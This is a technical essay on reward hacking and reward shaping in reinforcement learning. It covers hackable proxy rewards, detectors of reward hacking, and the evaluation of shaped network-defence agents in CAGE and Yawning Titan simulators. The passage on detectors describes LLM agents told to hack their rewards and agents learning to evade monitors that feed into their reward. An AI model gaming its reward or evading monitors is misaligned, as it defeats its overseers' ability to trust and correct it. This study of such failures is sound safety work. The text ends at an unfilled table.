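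The true reward sometimes fell even though proxy and true returns remained strongly correlated. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 episodes, both early in training and at the highest proxy reward. It was lower in the trained agents but usually still strongly positive. Only the merging case with average speed as the proxy had a negative correlation.

### Hackable pairs and correlated proxies

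Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy could never mislead. They call two reward functions *hackable*, for a given environment and set of policies, if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. In other words, the rewards rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, and raising one return can never lower the other.

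Consider a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if each policy always cleans the same rooms. It ignores the kitchen, but the kitchen's value can never outweigh a difference in the total value of the other rooms cleaned.

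This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, on half of all days, and another cleans only the kitchen, every day. The proxy gives them 0.5 and 0, while the owner values them at 0.5 and 1. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of policies includes all random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The same is true if the set is limited to nearly optimal policies or to nearly deterministic ones.

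By this standard, potential-based shaping is safe because it doesn't change the ranking, and almost any shaping that adds a new goal is hackable. With a finite set of policies, such as all deterministic ones, the proof leaves room for useful exceptions like the attic-and-bedroom proxy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in this part of the theory, requiring that the policies' visit counts (how often they take each action in each state) not all lie on one line. The visit counts of just two policies always lie on one line, so any reward that distinguishes the two must either match the original reward's ranking or reverse it.

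Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is very strict. A single reversed pair of policies makes two rewards hackable, even if training would never come near either policy. The researchers are more worried about simple policies with low proxy reward and high true reward. An agent may learn these early, giving people confidence in the proxy, and later abandon them.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose a definition of hacking that is closer to practice. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and require the proxy and the true reward to have a positive correlation r over the states and actions that this policy visits. Hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the base policy. In traffic, higher speeds go with shorter commutes as long as people drive normally. Human drivers almost never stop on a slip road indefinitely,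 so the correlation can't be used to predict what happens if a car does.

They also prove a limit on the damage. If both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

Here χ² measures how far the new policy's visits differ from the base policy's. Suppose r is 0.9, and a situation that took up 1% of the base policy's time now takes up half, with the rest shrinking in proportion. χ² is then about 24, and the proxy return has to rise by more than 2.1 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any gain in the true return. The formula guarantees no gain if the new policy visits situations that the base policy never did.

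In their traffic simulation, the base policy had a true reward of −2,280, and agents trained on the proxy alone fell to −57,380. Agents trained with a χ² penalty reached −1,150 at the best penalty weight tested. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) instead trains agents against the worst true reward that the correlation allows, and reports better worst-case results. Both approaches need a value for r, which the designer can measure if the true reward is available but otherwise has to guess.

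### Detectors for when the original reward is missing

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward. They gave each detector a *trusted policy*, a fairly small network with acceptable behaviour. The detector ran the policy under test, compared its actions with those the trusted policy would have chosen in the same states, and flagged it if the difference was large. The table gives each detector's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%. Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger are standard measures of the difference between probability distributions.

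| Task | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, misweighting | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, scope | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, ontological | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, misweighting | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, ontological | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

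Every detector did at best slightly better than guessing on at least one task, and nothing indicates in advance which detector to use. The samples are also tiny. Seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones give only 21 pairs, so 81.0% means the detector ordered 17 correctly. A more basic weakness is that a policy can differ from the trusted one because it is better.

Later detectors use more information. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, combined six detectors across 15 environments and checked the results against expert labels for 2,156 episodes. The experts confirmed 78.4% of the alarms, and the detectors found 81.7% of the hacking episodes. But two of the six detectors need the true reward. One of these raises an alarm when the correlation between proxy and true reward drops by more than 0.5. A designer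 who has the true reward can already see much of this in a good log. The other four look for odd patterns in the rewards, unusual action sequences, implausible scores and interference with the reward code.

For agents built on language models, a detector can also read the agent's written reasoning. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) describes a small network trained on records of agents working at a computer terminal. Its AUROC was 0.947, about the same as a large language model acting as judge, at roughly a ten-thousandth of the cost. Removing the reasoning lowered the network's AUROC to 0.621, and a version trained only on actions and their results reached 0.763. Large language model judges still scored 0.917 without the reasoning, so the actions contain evidence that the small network missed. All the hacking examples came from agents that researchers had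 told to hack, so unprompted hacking may look different.

If the reward includes a detector's verdict, the agent can learn to avoid detection instead of avoiding the behaviour. Pan and colleagues warned of this in 2022. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) studies this kind of training with monitors that read a model's internal activity or its output. It also compares simulated monitors that are right 90%, 70% or 50% of the time to examine the effect of accuracy.

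### A wrong reward or an undertrained agent?

When the log shows an agent doing the wrong thing, the reward may still be sound. Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, demonstrates this with a 5-by-5 grid made for teaching. The goal is eight steps from the start and gives a reward of 10. Two pits, each four steps from the start, normally give −10, and either one ends the episode. Every other step costs 0.1, and γ is 0.95. The best route to the goal takes seven ordinary steps and then the final one, so its return is

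10 × 0.95⁷ − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) ≈ 6.38

If a pit gives a reward of P instead, going straight there has a return of

P × 0.95³ − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) ≈ 0.857P − 0.285

The two are equal at P = 7.774. Below that threshold the goal is the better destination, and above it the pit is.

| Reward for the pit | Return from the goal | Return from the pit | Best policy | Trained agents that chose the pit |
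|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 6.38 | 4.0 | Goal | 10 of 10 |
| +20 | 6.38 | 16.86 | Pit | 10 of 10 |

The agents behave the same way in both rows, but for different reasons. At +20 the reward is wrong, and the agents have learned to maximise it. At +5 the reward still favours the goal, but every training episode ended in a pit, so the agents never learned what the goal was worth. They need wider exploration, and rewriting the reward would be fixing the wrong thing. Jueng at first mistook the +5 case for reward hacking.

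Solving the grid exactly by *value iteration* distinguishes a faulty reward from faulty training. The method starts with a guess at the value of every cell. It then repeatedly updates each guess to the highest total that any move from that cell gives, counting the reward plus γ times the value of the next cell, until the values stop changing. It uses the full rules of the grid and covers every cell, so poor exploration cannot affect the answer. If the exact solution also goes to the pit, the reward is at fault, but if it goes to the goal, the problem is in the training.

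When a task is too large to solve exactly, the designer can use a demonstration of the intended behaviour instead of a solution, as with the manually controlled bicycle. In the +5 case, a demonstration that reaches the goal in eight steps scores 6.38 against the agent's 4.0, so the agent has not found the best policy. The demonstration has to be reasonably good, because one that wanders for 16 steps scores only about 3.6, less than the agent, and the designer would wrongly blame the reward.

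Developers can also test competing explanations one at a time. *FARL* (2026), which automates the design of reinforcement learning systems, has a language model predict what each proposed change should improve before trying it. For example, if a robot keeps dropping an object, a change to the reward should make it hold on longer, while a change to what it observes should make its movements better directed. If the result is inconclusive, more training or another random seed may be needed before changing the reward.

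## Testing the trained agent on the original reward: a network-defence case

Training logs cover an agent that is still changing and exploring. To learn a shaping reward's final effect, the designer has to score the trained agent on the original reward and compare it with an agent that never received the bonus. In a well-documented case from automated network defence, agents earned bonuses for protecting certain servers. In a small network, one of them lost nearly twice as many points on the original reward as the agent without a bonus, but it did protect the servers better. A similar loss in the largest network came with no added protection.

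### How to run the test

The designer first freezes the policy so that the agent stops learning. Many agents sample their actions from learned probabilities. The frozen agent can keep sampling or always take its most probable action, but every agent in the comparison has to follow the same rule.

The test uses R alone, without λF and in its original units. Training programs often normalise rewards by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation, and then clip extreme values. This steadies learning, but if the program clips every reward at −5, a loss of 50 points counts the same as a loss of 5. It is easy to leave this code on by mistake. *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.evaluation*, from the Stable-Baselines3 library of learning algorithms, includes a warning that its test function may report altered rewards unless a monitor records them before other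 code changes them. The function also runs only ten episodes by default.

The unshaped agent needs the same learning algorithm and the same amount of training. Both agents should then meet the same random events. A simulator's random numbers all follow from a starting number called a *seed*, so two agents that run on the same seed have the same luck, at least at first. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the benefit for n seeds:

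variance with shared seeds = variance with separate seeds − (2/n) × covariance of the two agents' results

Suppose each agent's return has a standard deviation of 100 between seeds, and the two agents' returns have a correlation of 0.8. With 25 seeds, the standard error of the difference between their mean returns is about 28 points if the seeds are separate and 13 if they are shared. In a simulated economy with 22 seeds, Sharma estimated that a basic income lowered an index of wealth inequality by 0.039. With shared seeds, the 95% interval ran from a fall of 0.052 to a fall of 0.027. Treating the runs as independent widened the interval to between a fall of 0.097 and a rise of 0.018. Sharing seeds increases the standard error if the results are negatively correlated. It may also help less in network defence, because two defenders that act differently soon face different attacks.

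Evaluating a training method takes repeated training runs, because each run produces a different agent and even a thousand test episodes with one agent don't show how the next will perform. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls averages over three or five runs risky in the vast majority of cases. It also recommends comparing agents with very simple ones, even one that acts at random. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained each of their network defenders 25 times and tested it for 1,000 episodes. They counted compromised machines, a measure independent of the training reward.

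The result can also depend on the test conditions. In *Optimistic Policy Regularization*, Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026) gave a competition-winning network defender a bonus for actions that were common in its own best episodes. Against one attacker, a small bonus weight raised the original return over 100 steps from −15.31 to −14.80, while a weight ten times larger lowered it to −15.59. Against another attacker, the small weight lowered the return from −16.75 to −16.92. With three training seeds, differences this small could be chance. In *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023) ran a leading agent for 1,000 episodes in the same simulator and still had a 95% interval half a point wide.

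A return combines very different things into a single number, so the designer should also report what happened to the machines. The table compares a shaped agent with an unshaped one in the case where the bonus is meant to add a new goal.

| Original return | Bonus collected | Outcome the bonus was for | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same or higher | Much | Better | The bonus works and costs nothing |
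| Lower | Much | Better | The agent trades one goal for the other |
| Lower | Much | No better | The bonus rewards the wrong thing |
| Same | Little | No better | The agent has ignored the bonus |
| Lower | Little | No better | The bonus has disrupted training |

If the bonus is only meant to speed up learning, there is no second goal that could justify a lower return on the original reward, so a lower return after full training is a failure.

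### The network and its rewards

Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) provide enough figures in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* to apply this table. They started from CAGE Challenge 2, the simulator that Kiely and colleagues describe. It models a small company network that supports a factory, with separate areas for users' computers, company servers and the factory's operational machines. The attacker begins each episode in control of one user's computer. It then looks for other machines, breaks into them and takes full control of them, until it can disrupt a server the company needs.

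The defender takes one action per step. It can monitor the network, analyse a machine, set up a decoy, remove malicious software or restore a machine from a clean copy. Removal fails once the attacker has full control. Restoring always works, but it interrupts the machine's service.

Mujtaba and colleagues used a version of the network from *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025), which adds three payroll servers. In that paper's example, employees use these servers to submit their working hours and fetch their payslips. One server checks their passwords, one is a database and one runs the website. The smallest network has 16 machines, including the payroll servers, and an episode lasts 200 steps.

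The original reward at each step is

R = −0.1 × (ordinary machines the attacker controls − 1) − (servers it controls) − (1 if the defender restores a machine) − 10 × (1 if the attacker disrupts a machine)

The best possible return is 0. The formula subtracts 1 from the number of ordinary machines because the attacker always keeps its first one. Mujtaba and colleagues left the payroll servers out of this reward so that protecting them would be a separate goal. An attacker can therefore disrupt the payroll servers for a whole episode without reducing the defender's reward.

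The shaped agents trained on

R′ = normalised R + λ × bonus

Each shaped agent had one goal, which was confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality covered the password server and the database, integrity covered the password server and the website, and availability covered all three systems. The bonus was 1 if the defender's action helped the chosen goal and 0 otherwise.

Because the program normalises R, a λ of 3 equals three standard deviations of the original reward, not 3 points. If the standard deviation was 5 points during the ten warm-up episodes, the bonus for one protective action equalled 15 points, more than the 10-point penalty for a disruption. The weight at which the best policy changes therefore depends on how much the rewards varied early in training. The program also clips the normalised rewards, which limits the penalty for a very bad step.

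Mujtaba and colleagues trained five agents of each kind from different seeds, using the same standard algorithm, and tested them for 100 episodes on new seeds. They used several attackers. The *payroll attacker* wanders through the network looking for the payroll servers. The *factory attacker* also wanders, but targets the factory's operational server and ignores the payroll servers. *Direct attackers* already know the network and take the shortest path to the payroll servers.

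It is unclear which attacker the agents trained against. Mujtaba and colleagues first describe an attacker that switches at random between payroll servers and other machines, but later write that the agents trained against the payroll attacker. If the later account is right, tests against the factory attacker measure both how much the bonus harms performance and how well an agent handles an unfamiliar opponent.

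The outcome measure is adapted from the *resilience loss* proposed by Cadet and colleagues. It adds up successful disruptions of the payroll servers, weighting confidentiality at 0.6 and integrity and availability at 0.2 each. A disruption of the password server affects all three goals and counts 1.0, while a disruption of the database counts 0.8 and one of the website counts 0.4. Dividing by the largest possible total gives a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means the attacker disrupted the password server at every step.

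### Results in the small network

The table gives the results for 16 machines. The shaped agents have λ = 3. The "rewarded action" column gives the share of steps in which the agent took an action that helped its chosen goal. This share and the resilience loss come from the tests against the payroll attacker.

| Bonus | Rewarded action | Resilience loss | Original return, payroll attacker | Original return, factory attacker |
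|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.61 | −588 | −729 |
| Confidentiality | 90% | 0.27 | −723 | −774 |
| Integrity | 94% | 0.55 | −653 | −723 |
| Availability | 89% | 0.01 | −1,146 | −955 |

The availability agent almost eliminated disruptions of the payroll servers, but its return on the original reward was 95% worse than the unshaped agent's. Its return was 31% worse against the factory attacker, which did not attack the payroll servers, so protecting them brought no benefit.

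These figures do not fit well with what Mujtaba and colleagues write about the original return, which is that it stays relatively consistent as λ increases and, in one caption, that it improves. Against the payroll attacker, it fell for all three goals. For availability, it went from −588 without a bonus to −1,007 at λ = 1.5 and −1,146 at λ = 3. The change from 1.5 to 3 is fairly small, so "consistent" is a reasonable description if the shaped agents are compared only with each other, but not if they are compared with the unshaped agent. Mujtaba and colleagues note elsewhere that the availability agent with λ = 3 does worse than the unshaped agent, and offer this as an example of training against one attacker and meeting another. However, the loss is larger against the payroll attacker, which they name as the training opponent.

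The integrity agent took the rewarded action more often than any other agent in the table, yet resilience loss fell only from 0.61 to 0.55. The server weights may explain the small drop. This agent protects the password server and the website, so the attacker can still take the database, where each disruption has a weight of 0.8. The confidentiality agent leaves the website open, where each disruption has a weight of 0.4. If the attacker disrupts the one open server in 68% of steps, the losses should be about 0.54 for the integrity agent and 0.27 for the confidentiality agent, almost exactly the measured values. Both agents seem to have diverted the attack to another server without stopping it. This is consistent with what Cadet and colleagues observed, that an attacker who controls a server keeps disrupting it unless a defender intervenes.

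The direct attackers are a check on this explanation. One targets only the password server and the website, so it has no reason to move to the database. The integrity agent reduced resilience loss from 0.66 to 0.01 against this attacker.

So the integrity agent did what its bonus rewarded, but it is less certain that the bonus matched what people mean by integrity. Cadet and colleagues define an attack on integrity as one that modifies stored data, and give a company's financial records as an example. Many companies would keep such records in a database, which this bonus doesn't cover.

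### A price or a failure?

The original reward ignores the payroll servers, so any step the agent spends on them is one it can't spend on the machines that affect that reward. We should therefore expect some loss of original return, which the designer may have been willing to accept. A lower return doesn't prove that the bonus was a mistake, but the bonus isn't justified just because the loss can be described as a trade-off.

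In the small network, the availability agent gave up 558 points against the payroll attacker and reduced resilience loss by 0.60, or about 93 points for each 0.1 reduction. Against the factory attacker, it gave up 226 points without reducing resilience loss. The average number of points given up per 0.1 reduction therefore depends on how often each attack happens. It is about 131 if half of all attacks target the payroll servers and about 432 if only a tenth do.

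The agent should also give up no more of the original return than necessary. If another agent gives the same protection with a better original return, the difference is waste. With λ = 1.5, the availability agent had a return of −1,007 and a resilience loss of 0.11. Raising λ to 3 lowered the return by another 138 points and removed most of the remaining resilience loss, so neither weight is better on both measures.

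A shaping bonus can improve protection without lowering the original return. Against the direct attacker that targets confidentiality, the agent with the confidentiality bonus at λ = 1.5 reduced resilience loss from 0.83 to 0.08 and earned a slightly better original return than the unshaped agent (−295 against −317). *Improving Resilience Against Cyber-attacks via Reward-Shaped Reinforcement Learning* (Dasgupta, 2026) likewise found that shaping rewards based on the importance and condition of machines can make network defenders learn faster and defend better.

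The cause of the lost points also matters. An agent loses 1 point each time it restores a machine, so restores can account for at most 200 of the 558 points the availability agent lost per episode. The remaining points, at least 358, could come from 36 disruptions of factory machines, or from the attacker controlling two extra servers for most of the episode. A factory manager might accept one and not the other, and the published returns do not distinguish them.

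Even this breakdown is provisional, because the printed formula can't produce all the published returns. If the attacker controlled all 16 machines, all counted as servers, and at every step the defender restored one machine and the attacker disrupted one, the penalty would be 16 + 1 + 10 = 27 points per step, or 5,400 per episode, but another agent in the study lost 5,492. The program must have counted something the formula leaves out, perhaps several disruptions in a single step. Comparisons between agents still hold if the program scored them all the same way.

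Ideally, before they see the results, the designer and the people who run the network agree on how much of the original return they are willing to lose. They might require, for example, resilience loss to fall below 0.1 and the original return to drop by no more than 300 points against any attacker. The availability agent would meet the first condition and fail the second. Without such a limit, they may be tempted to describe any loss afterwards as necessary for safety.

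### Larger networks

Mujtaba and colleagues repeated the experiment with 31, 46 and 61 machines, and with more payroll servers, longer episodes and more training each time. The availability bonus still worked with 31 machines, where resilience loss fell from 0.60 to 0.02. In the two largest networks it mostly did not. These are the results against the payroll attacker:

| Machines | Availability bonus | Rewarded action | Resilience loss | Original return |
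|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | None | 0% | 0.59 | −2,102 |
| 46 | λ = 1.5 | 1% | 0.58 | −2,053 |
| 46 | λ = 3 | 6% | 0.48 | −2,974 |
| 61 | None | 0% | 0.61 | −2,358 |
| 61 | λ = 1.5 | 0% | 0.61 | −2,173 |
| 61 | λ = 3 | 0% | 0.61 | −2,938 |

Mujtaba and colleagues suggest that the learning signal from the bonus collapses in large networks. Agents there have more situations and actions to learn about, so the bonus may become too rare, or too small next to the original reward, to influence them. They would then behave almost as if there were no bonus.

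If the shaped agents had simply ignored the bonus, they should have about the same return on the original reward as the unshaped agent. With λ = 1.5, their return is about the same or slightly better. With λ = 3, it is 872 points worse with 46 machines and 580 points worse with 61, so those agents did not simply ignore the bonus.

As the previous section described, scoring an alternative policy on the shaped reward is a way to tell a wrong reward from unfinished learning. With 61 machines, the unshaped agent can serve as the alternative. Neither agent collects more than a few bonuses per episode, so their shaped returns depend almost entirely on the original reward, on which the unshaped agent scores 580 points higher. Ignoring the effects of clipping and discounting, the unshaped agent therefore also scores higher on the shaped reward. This means the shaped agent has not found the best policy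 for its reward, so training is at fault, even if the bonus is also flawed. One possible cause is that a rare bonus worth three standard deviations made the agent's estimates of future reward too noisy to learn from.

It is harder to say whether the bonus became too small. Normalising should prevent this, because λ = 3 is worth three standard deviations in a network of any size. But Mujtaba and colleagues also write that they scaled the bonus by the highest attainable score. If that score grows with the number of payroll servers, which rises from 3 in the smallest network to 12 in the largest, each protective action earns less in larger networks. A further experiment could test the other half of their explanation, that bonuses became too rare, by starting training from a policy that already protects the payroll servers. If the agent kept protecting them, the original problem was probably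 that the agent seldom encountered the bonus.

For confidentiality, the collapse partly reflects how it was measured. With 61 machines and λ = 3, the confidentiality agent took the rewarded action in only 6% of steps, but resilience loss still fell from 0.61 to 0.35. A few well-timed restores can apparently provide much of the benefit of constant protection. The agent did not return to unshaped behaviour, and the protection lowered its return on the original reward from −2,358 to −4,028.

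### Adjusting the policy after training

Mujtaba and colleagues propose leaving the reward alone and changing the agent's choices after training. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, used this method to reduce ethical violations by agents that play games. It mixes two policies:

probability of an action = (1 − α) × its probability under the trained policy + α × its probability under a protective policy

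The protective policy needs no reinforcement learning. It scores each action by how much the action would help the chosen goal in the next step, and gives higher probabilities to actions whose scores are closer to the best attainable. The agent acts as trained at α = 0 and follows only the protective policy at α = 1. Operators can change α or the goal during an attack, whereas adding a new reward bonus requires retraining the agent.

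For confidentiality in the small network, α = 0.5 reduced resilience loss from 0.61 to 0.29 and lowered the original return from −588 to −991. Raising α to 1 reduced the loss only slightly further, to 0.27, but lowered the return to −3,648. The bonus with λ = 3 was better than α = 0.5 on both measures, with a loss of 0.27 and a return of −723.

At α = 1 the agent takes the rewarded action 100% of the time. The protective policy and the measure use the same idea of a helpful action, so this result is true almost by definition and is weak evidence of protection. For availability, the agent trained with the bonus took the rewarded action less often than the α = 1 agent but had a lower resilience loss (0.01 compared with 0.09).

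The adaptive version sets α to 1 while the agent can see that a relevant payroll server is being disrupted, and to 0 otherwise. It reacts a step late, but it barely lowers the return when nobody attacks these servers. Against the factory attacker in the small network, the adaptive availability agent had a return of −724, almost the same as the unshaped agent's −729, while the agent trained with the bonus had −955.

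Against the payroll attacker, it kept resilience loss at 0.08 in networks of every size, and Mujtaba and colleagues recommend it as a balanced solution. The original returns are less encouraging, especially next to those of an agent that only watches the network and never intervenes:

| Machines | Never intervenes | Unshaped | Adaptive, availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | −3,199 | −588 | −1,842 |
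| 31 | −5,483 | −1,054 | −5,353 |
| 46 | −8,343 | −2,102 | −11,206 |
| 61 | −9,248 | −2,358 | −17,074 |

In the two largest networks, the adaptive agent does worse on the original reward than an agent that does nothing. This is probably because the defender loses no further points once an attacker has settled on a payroll server. If the defender drives the attacker out of every payroll server, it starts moving around the network again and takes over machines that do lose the defender points. The results for the α = 1 agents in the small network fit this explanation. Against the payroll attacker, the availability version lost about 5,500 points, while the confidentiality and integrity versions, which leave one payroll server open, lost about 3,600 each. Against the factory attacker, which does not target those servers, all three lost about 3,000. These results don't settle whether an original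 reward should favour letting an attacker settle on the payroll system.

The adaptive agent sacrifices much less return against direct attackers. With 61 machines, its return against the one that targets all three kinds of payroll server was −1,318, about 300 points below the unshaped agent's −1,015, and resilience loss fell from 0.69 to 0.14. Against another attacker in the same network, its return was almost 15,000 points below the unshaped agent's.

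## When the original reward is itself a poor measure

The previous section judged trained agents by the original reward. In network defence, that reward is usually a list of penalties whose sizes someone chose by judgement. In the case Mujtaba and colleagues studied, the list left out the payroll servers. A poor score may therefore result from a poor defender or a poor reward, and an agent may score well even when attackers do real damage. Two studies from 2026 examined this problem in widely used simulators. One counted the machines that attackers took over, regardless of the reward. The other traced a benchmark's scores to its code and found a penalty that the documentation does not mention.

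### Attacks that the reward does not register

A network simulator runs in steps. Usually the attacker acts, then the defender acts, and then the simulator computes the reward from the state of the network at the end of the step. Suppose the attacker controls two machines and takes a third, and the defender then restores one of them. The reward depends on the two machines that are still compromised, although the attacker held three during the step. Bates and colleagues therefore score each step by

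within-step score = max(compromised machines during the step, compromised machines at its end)

which is max(3, 2) = 3 in this example. A lower score is better.

The two ways of counting can give very different scores for the same defender. In *Less is more?* (2025), Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis describe a test network where the attacker strikes in 90% of steps and always succeeds. A defender that restores the machine at once ends every step with a clean network and earns a perfect reward. Yet the attacker has held a machine during 90% of steps, so the average within-step score is 0.9, which they explain is the best any defender can do when the attacker moves first. How much harm a brief intrusion does depends on how long a step lasts, which an abstract simulator doesn't specify. An attacker might need only seconds to copy a password but much longer to encrypt a disk.

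### Comparing five rewards

Bates and colleagues point out that simulators usually score agents with the same reward used to train them, so agents trained on different rewards have no common scale. They used the within-step score as a common scale to compare five rewards in the Yawning Titan simulator. The last column of the table gives the average number of compromised machines.

| Reward | Rule for each step | Within-step score |
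|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no machine is compromised | 2.69 |
| Sparse negative | −1 if every machine is compromised | 10.29 |
| Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above | 2.00 |
| Dense negative | −1 per compromised machine | 6.29 |
| Complex dense negative | −1 per compromised machine, plus a cost for most actions | 6.21 |

"Sparse" has a slightly different meaning here than in the first section. These rewards are zero in most states of the network, but a good defender can keep the network clean and receive the positive reward at almost every step.

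The machines formed a chain of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50, with the attacker entering at a fixed point. The defender could scan the network, restore a machine or set up a decoy. Bates and colleagues also varied who moved first. The table shows averages over all network sizes and orders of play. Each combination had 25 agents, and each episode had 100 steps. The 95% intervals for the best sparse reward (1.38 to 2.63) and the complex dense one (5.10 to 7.32) are far apart. A second learning algorithm gave a similar gap, 1.12 against 5.44.

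Most of the difference comes from the larger networks. With 2 machines, agents trained on the complex dense reward had slightly fewer compromised on average than those trained on the sparse positive-negative one (0.85 against 0.92), but with 50 they had far more (16.06 against 6.58). One of the published figures must be wrong, because it gives the complex dense agents an average of 8.73 compromised machines in a network of 5. The error doesn't change the conclusion, because even if that figure were 0, their overall average would still be about 5.9.

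The sparse negative reward did worst because it penalises only total failure. In a network of 50 machines, an agent that loses 49 receives the same reward as an agent that loses none. When the attacker moved first, agents trained on this reward had an almost perfect average return of 0.0, even though 9.3 machines were compromised. Once the agent can keep a single machine clean, the penalties stop and it has nothing left to learn from. Bates and colleagues also subtracted 1 from the sparse positive reward, so that a clean network earned 0 and any other network −1. In a network of 10 machines, agents trained on this version did almost as well as those trained on the original, so the minus sign is not the cause of the sparse negative reward's poor results.

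The dense rewards' poor performance is harder to explain. Bates and colleagues warn that such rewards can bias agents towards inferior strategies, but their results suggest another cause when the attacker moved first. Agents trained on the sparse positive reward restored a machine at every step and ended every step with a clean network. The complex dense reward deducts 0.5 points for each restore, so this behaviour would lose 50 points per episode under it. The agents trained on the complex dense reward lost 658 points on average. They had missed a policy that would have scored far higher under the same reward, so the problem was in the learning, not in what the reward favoured. A designer whose reward ranks behaviours correctly could therefore still need a different reward for training.

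### A closer contest in a more realistic network

Yawning Titan is very abstract, and in these tests every attack succeeded. Bates and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison in MiniCAGE, which Emerson, Bates and colleagues introduced in *CybORG++* (2024) as a fast version of the CAGE 2 company network from the previous section. Here the sparse positive reward was 1 for each step in which no machine was compromised and the attacker was confined to the users' part of the network. The sparse negative reward was −1 whenever the attacker disrupted the factory's operational server. They also tested the simulator's standard reward, which is dense.

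| Reward | Within-step score | Average of the worst 5% | Disruptions of the key server per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 1.29 | 3.11 | 0.28 |
| Sparse negative | 2.77 | 3.64 | 4.93 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 1.35 | 2.93 | 2.56 |
| Standard | 1.41 | 2.02 | 0.03 |

The advantage of the sparse positive reward almost disappears, and the 95% intervals for 1.29 and 1.41 overlap slightly. In the worst cases, the standard reward did clearly better. Its agents also allowed about a ninth as many disruptions of the key server. Disrupting that server is the attacker's goal in this simulator. The sparse negative agents, which were penalized only for those disruptions, allowed the most.

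The within-step score gives every machine the same weight, so it can't show which defender is better. Under the standard reward, the attacker gained administrator access to company servers about 22 times per episode and to the key server about 8 times, but hardly ever disrupted anything. Under the sparse positive reward, the figures were 1.3 and 0.3, and the attacker spent most of its effort on users' computers. Bates and colleagues consider the second pattern much safer. They suggest that sacrificing the company servers may be the best way to protect the key server in this simulator, but call that untenable in a real company. A factory manager who cared only about downtime might still prefer defenders trained with the standard reward.

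The standard reward has some oddly sized penalties that may explain the pattern. It deducts 1 point for a restore, as much as for leaving a user's computer compromised for ten steps. A defender therefore loses fewer points in the short run by ignoring those computers, even though the attacker has to pass through them to reach the servers. Agents trained on the standard reward restored users' computers 16 times per episode and company servers 57 times, while the sparse positive agents restored users' computers 63 times and company servers 3 times. The penalty for losing control of the key server is also the same as for any company server, although the attacker is then one action away from its goal.

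Another reason for caution about sparse rewards is that every episode starts with a clean or nearly clean network, so the agent is already in the state that earns the reward and only has to stay there. A beginner learning to ride a bicycle does not have this advantage, and it can disappear even in network defence. If the defender moves first and has no decoys, an attack leaves a machine compromised at the end of the step, and the network is clean only when the attacker happens to do nothing. In the 2025 experiments by Bates and colleagues, the sparse positive reward then did worse than the dense one in networks of 10 or more machines, with scores of 12.68 and 8.30 for 50 machines. Bates and colleagues do not claim that sparse rewards are better in general.

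An earlier study, *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2023), changed the CAGE 2 reward in several ways and scored the trained agents on the original version. Adding 0.1 or 1 point for each step without a penalty made no significant difference against an attacker that knew the network. Neither did making all penalties ten times larger. Dividing the penalties by ten does not change which policy is best, but it worsened the average score from −17.0 to −43.7 against an attacker that explored the network. A curiosity bonus did not help against either attacker. In their 2026 paper, the researchers called these results inconclusive and noted that they had judged the agents by reward alone.

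### An undocumented charge

A reward can also fail as a measure because the program does not compute what its users think it does. CAGE Challenge 4 is a later and larger benchmark in which five agents defend different parts of a military network for 500 steps. TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, the documentation published by the defence research partnership that runs the challenge, presents its tables as a complete list of the rewards. The tables list penalties for users who cannot do their work, users who cannot reach a service, and successful attacks.

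Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, found another penalty in the code. The team loses 1 point whenever it orders a restore. A restore takes five steps, and if an agent receives a new order while it is busy, the simulator discards the order without an error message but still deducts the point if it was a restore. The documented observations do not include whether an agent is busy.

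A penalty for restoring machines makes some sense, because users can't work on a machine during a restore. But TTCP already lists a penalty for this downtime, so the extra point seems to count some of the harm twice, which is one of the faults Knox and colleagues check for.

The charge has a large effect on published results. Researchers often compare new defenders with KEEP, which came fifth of 14 in the competition, and with H-MARL Expert, a later agent. Both have public code. Rice and colleagues ran each for 100 episodes with the same network seeds:

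| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
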